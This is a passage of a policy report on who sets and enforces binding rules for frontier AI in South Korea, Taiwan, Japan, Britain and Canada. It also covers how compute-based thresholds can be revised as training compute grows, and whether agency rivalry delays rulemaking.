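| 22 January 2026 | Act and decree take effect on schedule | None |
| 22 January 2027 at the earliest | Investigations and fines begin | Concern about the burden on industry |

None of the known delays came from a fight between ministries. Ministries may have fought in private, particularly during the 70 consultations, but the decree was ready on the day it was needed. The delay that matters most for developers is the grace period, which MSIT itself granted.

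### Taiwan's draft changes hands twice

The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which plans and funds research, published a draft AI law on 15 July 2024, and public consultation ran until mid-September. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) says that before publication the council held expert meetings and the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, called the ministries together to agree on the text.

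MODA then took over the draft in 2025, perhaps because a law on how businesses and government use AI fits a digital ministry better than a research council. The cabinet may also have wanted to speed up the project, since it had not sent the council's draft to the legislature in 2024. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

The cabinet had moved the work to MODA, but the ministry was in charge for less than a year. On 23 December 2025, the Legislative Yuan passed the law and made the NSTC the lead body again, as the Taipei Times (2025) reported. According to Focus Taiwan, this provision passed with the votes of two opposition parties, the Kuomintang and the Taiwan People's Party, which together had a majority. That suggests the governing party wanted a different lead body, most likely MODA.

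| Date | Step in Taiwan | Cause of any delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2024 | NSTC publishes its draft | None |
| September 2024 | Public consultation closes | None |
| 2025 | MODA takes over the draft | Change of ministry, with no known estimate of the time lost |
| 23 December 2025 | Legislature passes the Act and names the NSTC | Parties seem to have disagreed over the lead body |
| 14 January 2026 | Act takes effect | None |
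| 21 May 2026 | Cabinet announces the committee that the Act requires | Unknown |
| January 2028 | Deadline for bringing other laws into line | Two-year period, set by the Act |

The draft took just over 17 months to be adopted. The handover could have added several months, because a new team usually wants to consult again and rewrite. But the ministry might equally have revived a stalled draft. It is impossible to say which is more likely without knowing when in 2025 the handover took place.

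### What Taiwan's law requires now

The legislature split responsibility for AI among the NSTC, MODA and the cabinet. IAPP describes the NSTC as the primary regulator but says the Act leaves many practical tasks to MODA. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the NSTC is the central authority, MODA develops a system for classifying AI risks, and the cabinet sets up a National AI Strategy Special Committee. The cabinet announced that committee on 21 May 2026, according to the Taipei Times (2026), and the NSTC is drafting national guidelines for it to review.

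MODA has since issued the first version of its risk classification. Morrison Foerster explains that it is meant for sector regulators, which can use it to write their own AI rules, though businesses may also consult it. A health or financial regulator could therefore impose the first binding duties, using categories that MODA wrote under a law for which the NSTC is the lead agency.

For now, the Act places obligations only on the government. Its 20 articles give guiding principles without binding the private sector, according to Li and Hsiung in *AI Watch*. Focus Taiwan reports that it has no provisions for enforcing those principles. The company behind the example run could train its model in Taiwan without notifying anyone under this law, and a compute threshold would trigger no duties.

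According to Law.asia's *AI Basic Act*, the government must review its existing laws and regulations and fix gaps or conflicts within two years of January 2026. Until then, the authority for each field interprets its rules in line with the Act. Regulators must consult the data protection authority to avoid unnecessary collection of personal data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act including data protection regulation enters into force*.

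The dispute over the lead body may therefore matter more in the next year than it did in 2025, because someone will have to draft the rules if the review makes them binding on frontier models. The NSTC is the lead body in law and has access to researchers, while MODA has written the only risk categories so far. The new committee sits above both and could decide which of them leads.

### Japan starts with the cabinet

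Japan avoided choosing between ministries by putting the whole cabinet in charge. Its government approved an AI bill in February 2025, and parliament passed it that May. The law created an AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister leads and every minister belongs to. The headquarters drafted a national plan that the cabinet adopted in December 2025, and individual ministries carry out their parts. The bill passed quickly, but it requires little of companies. They must cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful uses of AI and give advice, but the law has no fines and no compute threshold. Ministries have less reason to fight over such a law because the winning ministry would gain hardly any power over developers.

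## Who would set frontier AI rules in Britain and Canada?

Neither Britain nor Canada has binding rules for frontier models, though both governments planned to write some. The British government promised a law in July 2024 but has not published a draft. The Canadian government put a bill before Parliament in 2022, but it died in January 2025. A British government office tests many of the leading models before release, but it has no legal power over the companies that make them.

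### How Britain's testers get access

That office is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute and responsibility for AI strategy were to move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates policy.

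The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Transformer found that the institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISI and a far larger budget.

Developers give the institute their models before release under voluntary agreements, and in return skilled testers find faults in them. According to Transformer, OpenAI's release documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISI found. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the institute was the only body outside the United States with early access to the Mythos models.

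Access of this kind can disappear quickly. In September 2026, the White House was reported to have asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. In a letter published that month, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was "very confident" that this would continue, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

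So the institute needs the US government's goodwill as well as the companies'. A British law compelling developers to share their models wouldn't remove its dependence on the US government, which could order a company to withhold a model that British law required it to share.

The institute's main partner inside government is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that helps organisations defend their computers. When the institute finds out what a model can attack, the NCSC can warn the likely victims. The NCSC's head said in December that it had recently alerted companies in real time to threats to their refrigeration systems. In October the government gave the two bodies and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) the joint task of working out how to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents, according to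 Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

The institute also has influence with government leaders. Transformer noted in the summer that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ had become the institute's interim director. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that on 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that the institute believed AI might advance faster than anyone's ability to control it. At the same hearing, he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. CAISI has far less influence. But a developer that dislikes the British institute's findings can still release its model.

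### The promise of a law

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The party won, and that July the King's Speech, which lists the government's planned laws, repeated the idea. Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* points out that neither the speech nor the briefing notes explained what the law would require. According to PoliticsHome's *Stakes are too high for the AI Bill to be further delayed* (2025), the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said on 26 July that the government remained committed to legislation. In November 2024 he said the law would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body with more independence from ministers.

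Nothing followed in 2025, and Liz Kendall replaced Kyle that September. By March 2026 the AI minister was saying that the institute needed no new statutory powers because the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong (Hersey, 2026, *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern*). That speed is hard to believe, because the government had by then failed for 20 months to produce a draft. The 2026 King's Speech did not mention an AI bill, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*.

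The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models made ministers more open to a law for a while. In August Narayan said he would consider compulsory testing before release if it seemed likely to help (ITPro, *Reports*). In September the government declined to back Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, though it was "exploring" narrower action (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

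The government then decided to seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI that November. The compact would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and keeping AI away from people who would misuse it. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and argued that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it forced companies to submit to testing.

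### What held it up

Relations with Washington are the best-supported explanation. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to stay close to the new Trump administration, and Labour sources said companies might otherwise avoid Britain. Reynolds has now made a similar argument on the record, saying that having "no one to regulate" would be just as bad as having all the companies and no regulation, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*.

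His fear of losing models is reasonable but may be exaggerated. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The EU's rate is only four percentage points higher, though it has far more law on AI and data. Early access for government testers may be easier to lose than access for customers. But the European Commission failed to get access to Mythos in May, before its enforcement powers had begun, so that failure doesn't show that compulsion backfires.

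Copyright also delayed the AI bill, at least in 2025. Musicians, writers and film-makers wanted AI companies to reveal which works they trained on. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes how the two houses of Parliament sent a separate data bill back and forth over the question. In June 2025 *The Guardian* reported that Kyle now wanted one large bill covering both safety and copyright, which would postpone it by at least a year. That plan tied a rule for a handful of developers to a dispute involving publishers across the country. The copyright dispute doesn't explain why the government still had no bill in late 2026.

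Ministers' priorities changed too. Hersey describes a government that had become more interested in building up British AI than in preventing harm from it.

There is much less evidence of a fight between departments. Burnham's reorganisation did cause disruption. Narayan's post is now split between the Cabinet Office and Reynolds's business department, and Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports industry estimates that the changes could cause a six-month delay. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. But the reorganisation came two years after the promise. Narayan and Reynolds have sounded different on compulsory testing, which might be a real disagreement or a change of policy between August and December.

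### Who would enforce British rules?

The British government has not named a regulator for the promised law. The AI Security Institute is the obvious candidate because it already has the engineers. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposes that the institute monitor developers and enforce a ban on superintelligence. In the House of Lords, Lionel Tarassenko has tried to give it statutory powers through amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill on protecting essential services.

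Other proposals would create a new body. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and step in when it identifies harm. The group complains that findings from UK model testing don't lead to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Lord Birt has proposed an Office for Cyber Resilience with a wide remit, and Lord Holmes once introduced a bill for a single AI regulator. The government rejects a single regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

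Giving the powers to the existing institute would be quicker, and Britain would not have to hire a second team of scarce specialists. The risk is that companies would be less willing to show unfinished models to a tester that could fine them. That risk would be smaller if the law gave the institute a right of access and left penalties to another body.

The cyber bill is now the most likely source of legal power over AI developers. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that when Narayan set out his plans on 12 October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Within days the government added a clause to the bill. Smith reads the clause as a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, because a developer could count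 as a critical supplier if, say, an energy company used its model.

Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes the clause much more narrowly, as letting the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. He adds that when Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Smith opposes the clause and Miller's company monitors AI agents, so neither is neutral. On either reading, though, the trigger is unrelated to compute. A developer could do the 1.2×10²⁶ run in Britain without having to report it under any AI law.

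The bill also divides the work in a new way. DCMS is responsible for the bill, while the institute with expertise in the models is in the Cabinet Office.

### Canada's commissioner inside the ministry

Canada's government got further than Britain's. In June 2022 the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as the third part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. The act would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. The minister could have ordered a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The worst offences would have carried fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

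The bill contained no compute threshold. It let the cabinet define "high-impact" by regulation, so ministers could have changed the law's scope without returning to Parliament. In late 2023, Champagne proposed amendments that would have added duties for general-purpose systems.

The bill would have allowed, but not required, the minister to designate a senior department official as AI and Data Commissioner to help run this system. The commissioner would have had only the powers the minister chose to delegate. The department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, is also responsible for helping Canadian AI companies grow.

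Critics, including law professor Teresa Scassa, objected that such a commissioner would not be independent. A minister who had just announced funding for a company might be reluctant to let a subordinate order that company to shut down a product, and the subordinate would find it hard to insist. Many wanted a regulator outside the department, like Canada's privacy commissioner.

The department replied in a companion paper in March 2023 that in such a new field the people writing the rules and the people enforcing them needed to work closely together, and that the commissioner's work would be separate from the department's other activities. The argument for working closely is fair for a law whose details did not yet exist. But the separation depended on the department's good behaviour, because the bill did not protect the commissioner from being overruled or replaced. Champagne's amendments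 would have set out the commissioner's powers more clearly but kept the post in the department.

A House of Commons committee began reviewing C-27 clause by clause in spring 2024 but stalled over the privacy part, especially a plan for a new tribunal to hear appeals. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the governor general, on his advice, ended the parliamentary session. C-27 lapsed along with every other unfinished government bill. The dispute over independence may have taken up some of the committee's time, but it did not kill the bill, and there is no sign that a rival ministry was trying to take the job. Attaching the AI rules to a privacy bill probably did more harm, much as adding copyright did in Britain.

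Canada was left with voluntary measures. Companies can sign a code of conduct on advanced generative AI that the department published in September 2023. In November 2024 the government also opened the Canadian AI Safety Institute within the innovation department, with C$50 million over five years, or about C$10 million a year. That is roughly a twelfth of the British institute's budget. Like the British institute, the Canadian one has no power to make a developer hand over a model. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said he would not bring the old bill back in full and wanted to avoid too much emphasis on regulation. By the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a replacement.

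## Who may change a threshold, and can they keep up with the technology?

Laws and bills with compute thresholds vary widely in how hard they make the threshold to change. This table gives rough estimates of how long a change would take once officials decide on it, based on the steps each procedure requires and how long similar steps have taken.

| Threshold | Who can change it | Main steps | Rough time |
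|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10²⁵ | European Commission | Expert consultation, then three to six months for objections | 6 to 12 months |
| South Korea, 10²⁶ | Government, by presidential decree | Ministry draft, public comment, cabinet approval | 6 to 12 months |
| S. 2938 (bill), 10²⁶ | Energy Secretary together with Congress | Agency rule, then a joint resolution | 18 months or more |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), 10²⁶ | Under Secretary of Commerce, upwards only | Agency rule with public comment | 12 to 18 months |
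| California, 10²⁶ | Legislature and governor | Yearly recommendation, then a new law | About a year |
| New York, 10²⁶ | Legislature and governor | New law | About a year |
| NSA's classified test | NSA director | Consultation inside the government | Days or weeks |

### What happens if nobody acts

The European Commission must amend its threshold "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art. It does this through a *delegated act*, a rule that legislators have authorised it to make. Article 97 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to consult experts from every member state first. Parliament and the Council then have three months to block the act, though they can't rewrite it, and either can extend that period by another three months. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect. Either body can also revoke the Commission's power at any time.

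Under S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, whether or not it used compute. The change would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution and the president signed it or Congress overrode a veto. The bill sets no deadline for a vote, so a new American threshold would fail if legislators did nothing, whereas a European one would take effect. BIS needed more than ten months just to propose its reporting rule in 2024, so 18 months for both a rule and a resolution is optimistic.

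Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending without Congress's approval, but could not lower them. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the official would have to aim them at developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. The bill's 180-day deadlines apply to other rules, so the Under Secretary would not have to update the thresholds promptly. If a model trained with 5×10²⁵ operations turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover others like it.

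South Korea's compute threshold is in a decree, which the government can amend without parliament. The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* reports a 40-day comment period for the original decree, which took effect four and a half months after its first draft. Before that, the Ministry of Science and ICT had planned to publish drafts by the end of June 2025 but missed that date by more than two months, according to the Stimson Center. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains that the ministry also drafted a separate notice combining the compute threshold with risk-based criteria. Ministries can normally amend a notice without going back to the cabinet, so those criteria may be easier to update than the threshold in the decree.

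In California, the Department of Technology only recommends changes, and the legislature has to pass them. New York's threshold is also in a statute, so changing it would normally take a new law. The NSA's director, who only has to consult a few officials, has the quickest procedure by far.

### How far the frontier moves in the meantime

The latest figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, show that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs more than double during a six-month procedure. Over 18 months they grow about elevenfold:

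5^1.5 ≈ 11.2

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows four to six times a year, or 8 to 15 times over 18 months. Even at the slower rate of 3.3 times a year that Stanford HAI found among notable models, it would grow sixfold over the same period.

Suppose a regulator wants to cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ operations, so the regulator proposes a threshold of 5×10²⁵. If the change takes 18 months and growth continues at fivefold a year, the largest run will use about 5.6×10²⁷ operations by the time the new threshold takes effect, more than 100 times the threshold.

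The regulator could allow for the delay by proposing 5.6×10²⁶ at the start. That threshold would be a seventh of the largest run if growth turned out to be fourfold and a thirteenth if it was sixfold, both close to the intended tenth. A forecast could therefore make up for most of the delay. A law could do the same by raising its threshold on a fixed schedule, but none of the laws and bills in the table appears to do so.

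Forecasts would be wrong if the trend broke. Developers have been lengthening their training runs by a factor of about 1.4 each year, but Epoch AI thinks runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and it expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and the other trends continued, growth in training compute would fall from 5 to about 3.6 times a year. Developers might keep up the pace by using more chips instead.

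### How many models are over the line?

Epoch AI's list of 33 models at or above 10²⁵ includes only two that it estimates at more than 10²⁶: Grok-3, at 4.6×10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5×10²⁶. It labels the second estimate speculative. Grok 4, which is not on the list, is a third model above 10²⁶. The list is more than a year old, so the number is almost certainly higher now. Epoch AI could not estimate the compute for eight of the 33, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found another 22 models that might be over 10²⁵.

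The European threshold, once about half of GPT-4's estimated compute, is now a fiftieth of Grok 4's.

The number of models covered by the 10²⁶ threshold will probably rise quickly too. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected 235 notable models above it by 2030 in its middle scenario, 61 in its cautious one and 528 in its aggressive one. Epoch counted a base model and its later refinements as one, so a regulator that treated each refined version as a new model would have many more to deal with.

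### Why a fixed number catches the wrong models

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more ordinary developers. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. If rental prices fell to match, the $150 million example run would cost about $20 million five years later. A mid-sized company could afford that, though the resulting model would probably be far behind the frontier.

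The same number can also miss dangerous models, because developers have several ways to get more ability from less training compute.

**More efficient training** is the most general reason a threshold becomes outdated. Researchers keep finding better methods and data, so the compute needed for a given level of ability falls every year. A threshold that covered the first model able to help with a serious cyberattack might not cover later models that have the same ability but were trained with less compute.

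**Distillation**, or training a small model on a larger one's answers, can make the small model nearly as capable with a fraction of the compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning, or adjusting a finished model, also takes little compute, typically less than 1% of that used for the original training. For the example model, that is at most 1.2×10²⁴ operations, well below every threshold in the table. Whether the law covers the new model depends on whether the original run counts towards its total.

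**Reinforcement learning after pre-training** rewards a model for reaching good answers, such as a correct solution to a maths problem. It used to take about 1% of the training budget. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that industry observers put the share at 10 to 20% by mid-2025. The paper's example is OpenAI's o1, which was trained this way to reason before it answers and was released in September 2024. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, though its training almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ operations.

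**Computation at the time of use** doesn't count toward the total. A user can let a model reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer. At about two operations per parameter for each token, the example model needs about 10¹⁷ operations for an answer of 100,000 tokens. A thousand attempts take 10²⁰, less than a millionth of the training run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that techniques like these could let a model trained with 10²⁴ operations do what would otherwise take 10²⁶. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but if they are even roughly right, a model at a tenth of the EU threshold could matter more than one well above it.

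There is some evidence that these methods have changed the pace of progress. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index. The best score on that index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of longer thinking from that of extra training, so it can't show how much a total for training compute misses.

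The methods also make the total harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if a developer uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. They also ask whether a model that keeps learning from its users is still in training. A regulator could answer these questions, but it would need to write detailed answers and revise them often. Two states might answer them differently, and the same threshold would then cover different models in each.

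### Test what the model can do

The most direct alternative is to test for dangerous abilities, as the NSA does for hacking. European law also allows for such tests, since the Commission can add benchmarks for judging "high impact capabilities" by delegated act.

The body in charge needs the staff, access and computers to run such tests. It also has to decide how long the model may think and which tools it may use, because both affect the result. If testers give a model ten minutes and a criminal gives it a week, the model may pass a test it should fail. Test results also come later than a compute estimate would.

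Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that if a company's duties begin only when somebody finds a dangerous ability, the company has a reason not to look for one. This objection is strong where regulators rely on companies' own tests and weaker where the government tests every leading model itself. But a government that does its own testing needs some other way to decide which models count as leading.

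Some critics would rely more on checks after release. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a technology think tank in Washington, calls compute an unreliable predictor of risk. It recommends that South Korea drop this measure and have its AI Safety Research Institute examine systems after deployment. Such checks could work for a faulty hiring tool, but they would come too late for a model with public weights that helps people make weapons.

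### Regulate the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing coverage on the developer's spending. Their sample legal text would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. (Ball joined the White House science office after working on the paper.) A covered company would be responsible for all its risky activities, including how it protects its technical secrets and uses models internally. A threshold applied to individual models can miss such dangers, for example when a developer runs dozens of small models together and none of them exceeds the threshold.

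The regulator would need accountants more than engineers, because it would have to see the company's books, decide which spending counts as AI research, and add up the spending of affiliated firms. Governments already do similar work for tax and banking.

Recent spending figures cast doubt on Ball and Ramakrishnan's expectation that a spending trigger would need changing much less often than a compute threshold. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A company that spends $100 million today and triples its spending every year would pass $1 billion in just over two years.

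An outdated spending threshold does less damage than an outdated compute threshold. It still covers only companies with a billion dollars to spend, so it won't apply to a university or a small start-up as chips get cheaper. Its main weakness is that it can miss a small company with a dangerous model. A firm that distils or modifies someone else's model might never spend close to $1 billion.

### Combining the tests

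Most of the newer laws combine several criteria, and their coverage depends on whether a model must meet all of them or just one. South Korea's law requires a model to meet all three of its conditions, so it covers fewer models than a compute threshold alone would. A dangerous model trained with little compute is not covered because it fails the first condition. California likewise puts most duties only on developers that have both a large model and high revenue.

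The Commission can also designate models below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It may update the criteria for designation, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII*, by delegated act too. Designation handles distillation and longer reasoning at inference better than a lower threshold would, because the Commission can pick out one small model without covering hundreds of others. But it requires more of the AI Office, which has to notice the model, gather evidence and give reasons that would hold up in court.

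### Compute as a first filter

Critics and defenders of compute thresholds partly agree. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, objects that a single number departs from the principle that laws should not depend on a particular technology. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies, but they concede that nobody has devised a better trigger based on a model's technical properties. Ansari wants much more oversight of how people use models, but would still use training compute to find the models worth examining.

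Erben and colleagues admit that the link between initial training compute and ability has weakened, but they consider compute the best measure available before a model is in use. They recommend using it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They do not think it can track a fixed level of danger over the years, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach that level.

Compute can probably work as a filter for frontier models, because very few reach the frontier without a huge training run, even if they also rely on reinforcement learning and long reasoning. The filter would still miss some small models, so the regulator also needs a power like the Commission's to designate them. Using compute this way also makes it essential to revise the threshold, because one that covers 15 models one year may cover 60 the next.

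A law could avoid threshold revisions by covering the 15 models trained with the most compute, but a developer doesn't know its rivals' totals, so it couldn't tell whether its own model was covered. A regulator that collects every developer's totals could rank the models and publish a compute threshold once or twice a year, which would give developers a fixed figure to plan around.

### Flexibility, certainty and control

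The EU's experience suggests that a quick procedure isn't enough to keep a threshold current. The Commission has had the power to change its threshold since August 2024. In July 2025, experts who had helped write the EU's code of practice called for a higher one, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). The Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). By April 2026 it still hadn't committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The threshold was still 10²⁵ when the Digital Omnibus amended the Act in July 2026.

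Legislators passed that law in less time than the Commission spent considering the threshold. The Commission proposed the law on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council had both adopted it by the end of June, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*. They hurried because the rules on high-risk systems were about to take effect. The threshold had no such deadline and did not change. Requiring the Commission to review the threshold by a set date, and to publish its reasons if it kept it, would probably do more to keep it up to date than shortening the period for objections.

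The choice of threshold is also political. France and Germany pushed for a higher one to reduce the burden on local firms. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Mistral's two largest listed models used 1.1×10²⁵ and 2.1×10²⁵ operations. Both are covered now, but raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would exclude them. Only two of the 25 listed models with numerical estimates would remain above the threshold. There may be good technical reasons to raise it, but a government with a national company to protect also has an interest in where it is set.

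For that reason, it makes sense to let legislators block a change. Requiring them to approve every change, as S. 2938 would require of Congress, gives them more control than they need and would probably leave the law years behind the technology. Under the NSA's procedure, by contrast, the director can respond almost immediately to a new danger, but companies can't plan around a secret threshold, and outsiders can't tell whether a change reflects new evidence or pressure from the White House.

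Raising a threshold also affects developers differently from lowering it. If officials raise it, some companies are freed from duties and need little warning. If they lower it, a company may owe the government a safety plan for a model it has already begun to train. Longer notice would remove most of that unfairness, and so would applying the new threshold only to training runs that start after it takes effect. The FRONTIER Act rules out reductions altogether, which protects companies from surprises but leaves the public relying on Congress to lower the threshold if smaller models become dangerous. The act also lets an official who dislikes the law raise the threshold until it covers hardly anyone, unless a court finds that the new threshold leaves out developers who pose catastrophic risks.

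## Do conflicts between agencies delay binding rules or speed them up?

When two agencies want control of the same subject, the effect on timing depends largely on whether the law requires them to agree. Either agency can delay a rule that both must sign. If each may act alone, a dispute need not stop either from issuing a rule, and each has some reason to do so first.

### When several bodies must agree

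*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) sorts shared power in the US government into four kinds. Two agencies may have the same job, as the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission do in competition law. They may do similar jobs for different products, or have different missions that force them to cooperate on some tasks. Or the law may require every agency involved to approve before anything can happen. Freeman and Rossi expect the worst deadlocks in the last kind, because each agency has a veto.

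Simple arithmetic shows why vetoes should cause delay. Suppose each agency has an 80% chance of accepting a text within a year, and each decides independently. With one agency, the rule is on time 80% of the time. With five, the chance that all of them accept in time is much lower:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

With seven it is about 21%. These figures are too pessimistic if a president or ruling party can pressure all the agencies at once, because the agencies' decisions are then no longer independent.

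Approvals also take longer when agencies review an application one after another instead of at the same time. Companies that wanted to build power lines across federal land used to apply to each agency in turn. Congress told the Energy Department in 2005 to coordinate the process, and nine agencies signed an agreement the next year, but applicants still had to go to each agency separately. In 2009 the nine agencies signed a new agreement to review applications together, with clear time limits. If each agency needs two months, reviewing at the same time cuts the total from 18 months to two.

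It isn't always obvious who has a veto. US agencies planning a major project only have to consult the wildlife agencies about endangered species. But an agency that ignores their advice risks penalties and may lose in court, so Freeman and Rossi consider the advice close to a veto in practice. BIS's duty to consult three departments about its reporting conditions was much weaker.

### When any one may act alone

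The case for rivalry assumes that agencies want to keep their powers and gain new ones. Gersen (2014), in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, explains that a legislature could give two agencies overlapping authority, watch which one develops expertise, and then give that agency the whole job. Each agency knows this in advance, so each has a reason to work hard.

The argument assumes that agencies want more work and that legislators can tell who did the work well. Gersen doubts both assumptions. The political scientist James Q. Wilson observed that agencies often avoid new tasks, which can blur their mission and give them more ways to fail. If legislators see only results, not effort, both agencies may work less hard.

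Overlap can also tempt each agency to leave an expensive job to the other. Suppose an agency with sole responsibility has a 50% chance of acting within a year. If two agencies each kept that 50% chance, at least one would act 75% of the time. But if each relaxed and its own chance fell to 25%, the result would be worse than with one agency:

1 − 0.75² ≈ 0.44

Ting (2003) reaches a similar conclusion in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, using a game theory model. A political leader chooses how many agencies to assign to a task, and each agency has its own policy views and decides how hard to work. Extra agencies help the leader most when the agencies' views differ from the leader's. They help less if even one agency broadly agrees with the leader, and cooperation problems can make several agencies less effective than one. The leader may not need a backup at all if they can take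 the job away from an agency that performs badly. The model is about whether leaders get the policy they want, so it supports claims about speed only indirectly.

Li (2019) distinguishes fights over jurisdiction from competition between agencies whose powers are settled, and argues that models should allow for agencies' tendency to expand their own remits. An agency unsure of its jurisdiction may act early to establish a claim, even if nobody has promised to reward it.

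Legislators could try to make agencies race to finish rules. American Banker's *Would you snooze you lose provisions get agencies to finish rules*, an opinion piece, considers taking a rule away from an agency that misses its deadline and giving it to another. But an agency that never wanted to write the rule would be glad to lose it, and the article suggests that the agency would have to lose something bigger. It also points out that when several agencies share responsibility for a rule, it is hard to know which one to punish.

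### What happened under the Dodd-Frank Act

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, is the best-known test of joint rulemaking. It required a large group of financial regulators to write about 400 new rules, some of them jointly.

Regulators were usually late. According to Gersen, 200 of the act's deadlines had passed by the start of 2012, and regulators had missed 149 of them. By February 2013, they had missed 63% of the deadlines and finished 37% of the rules, according to a count by the law firm Davis Polk cited in *Dodd-Frank* (Katz 2013), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation.

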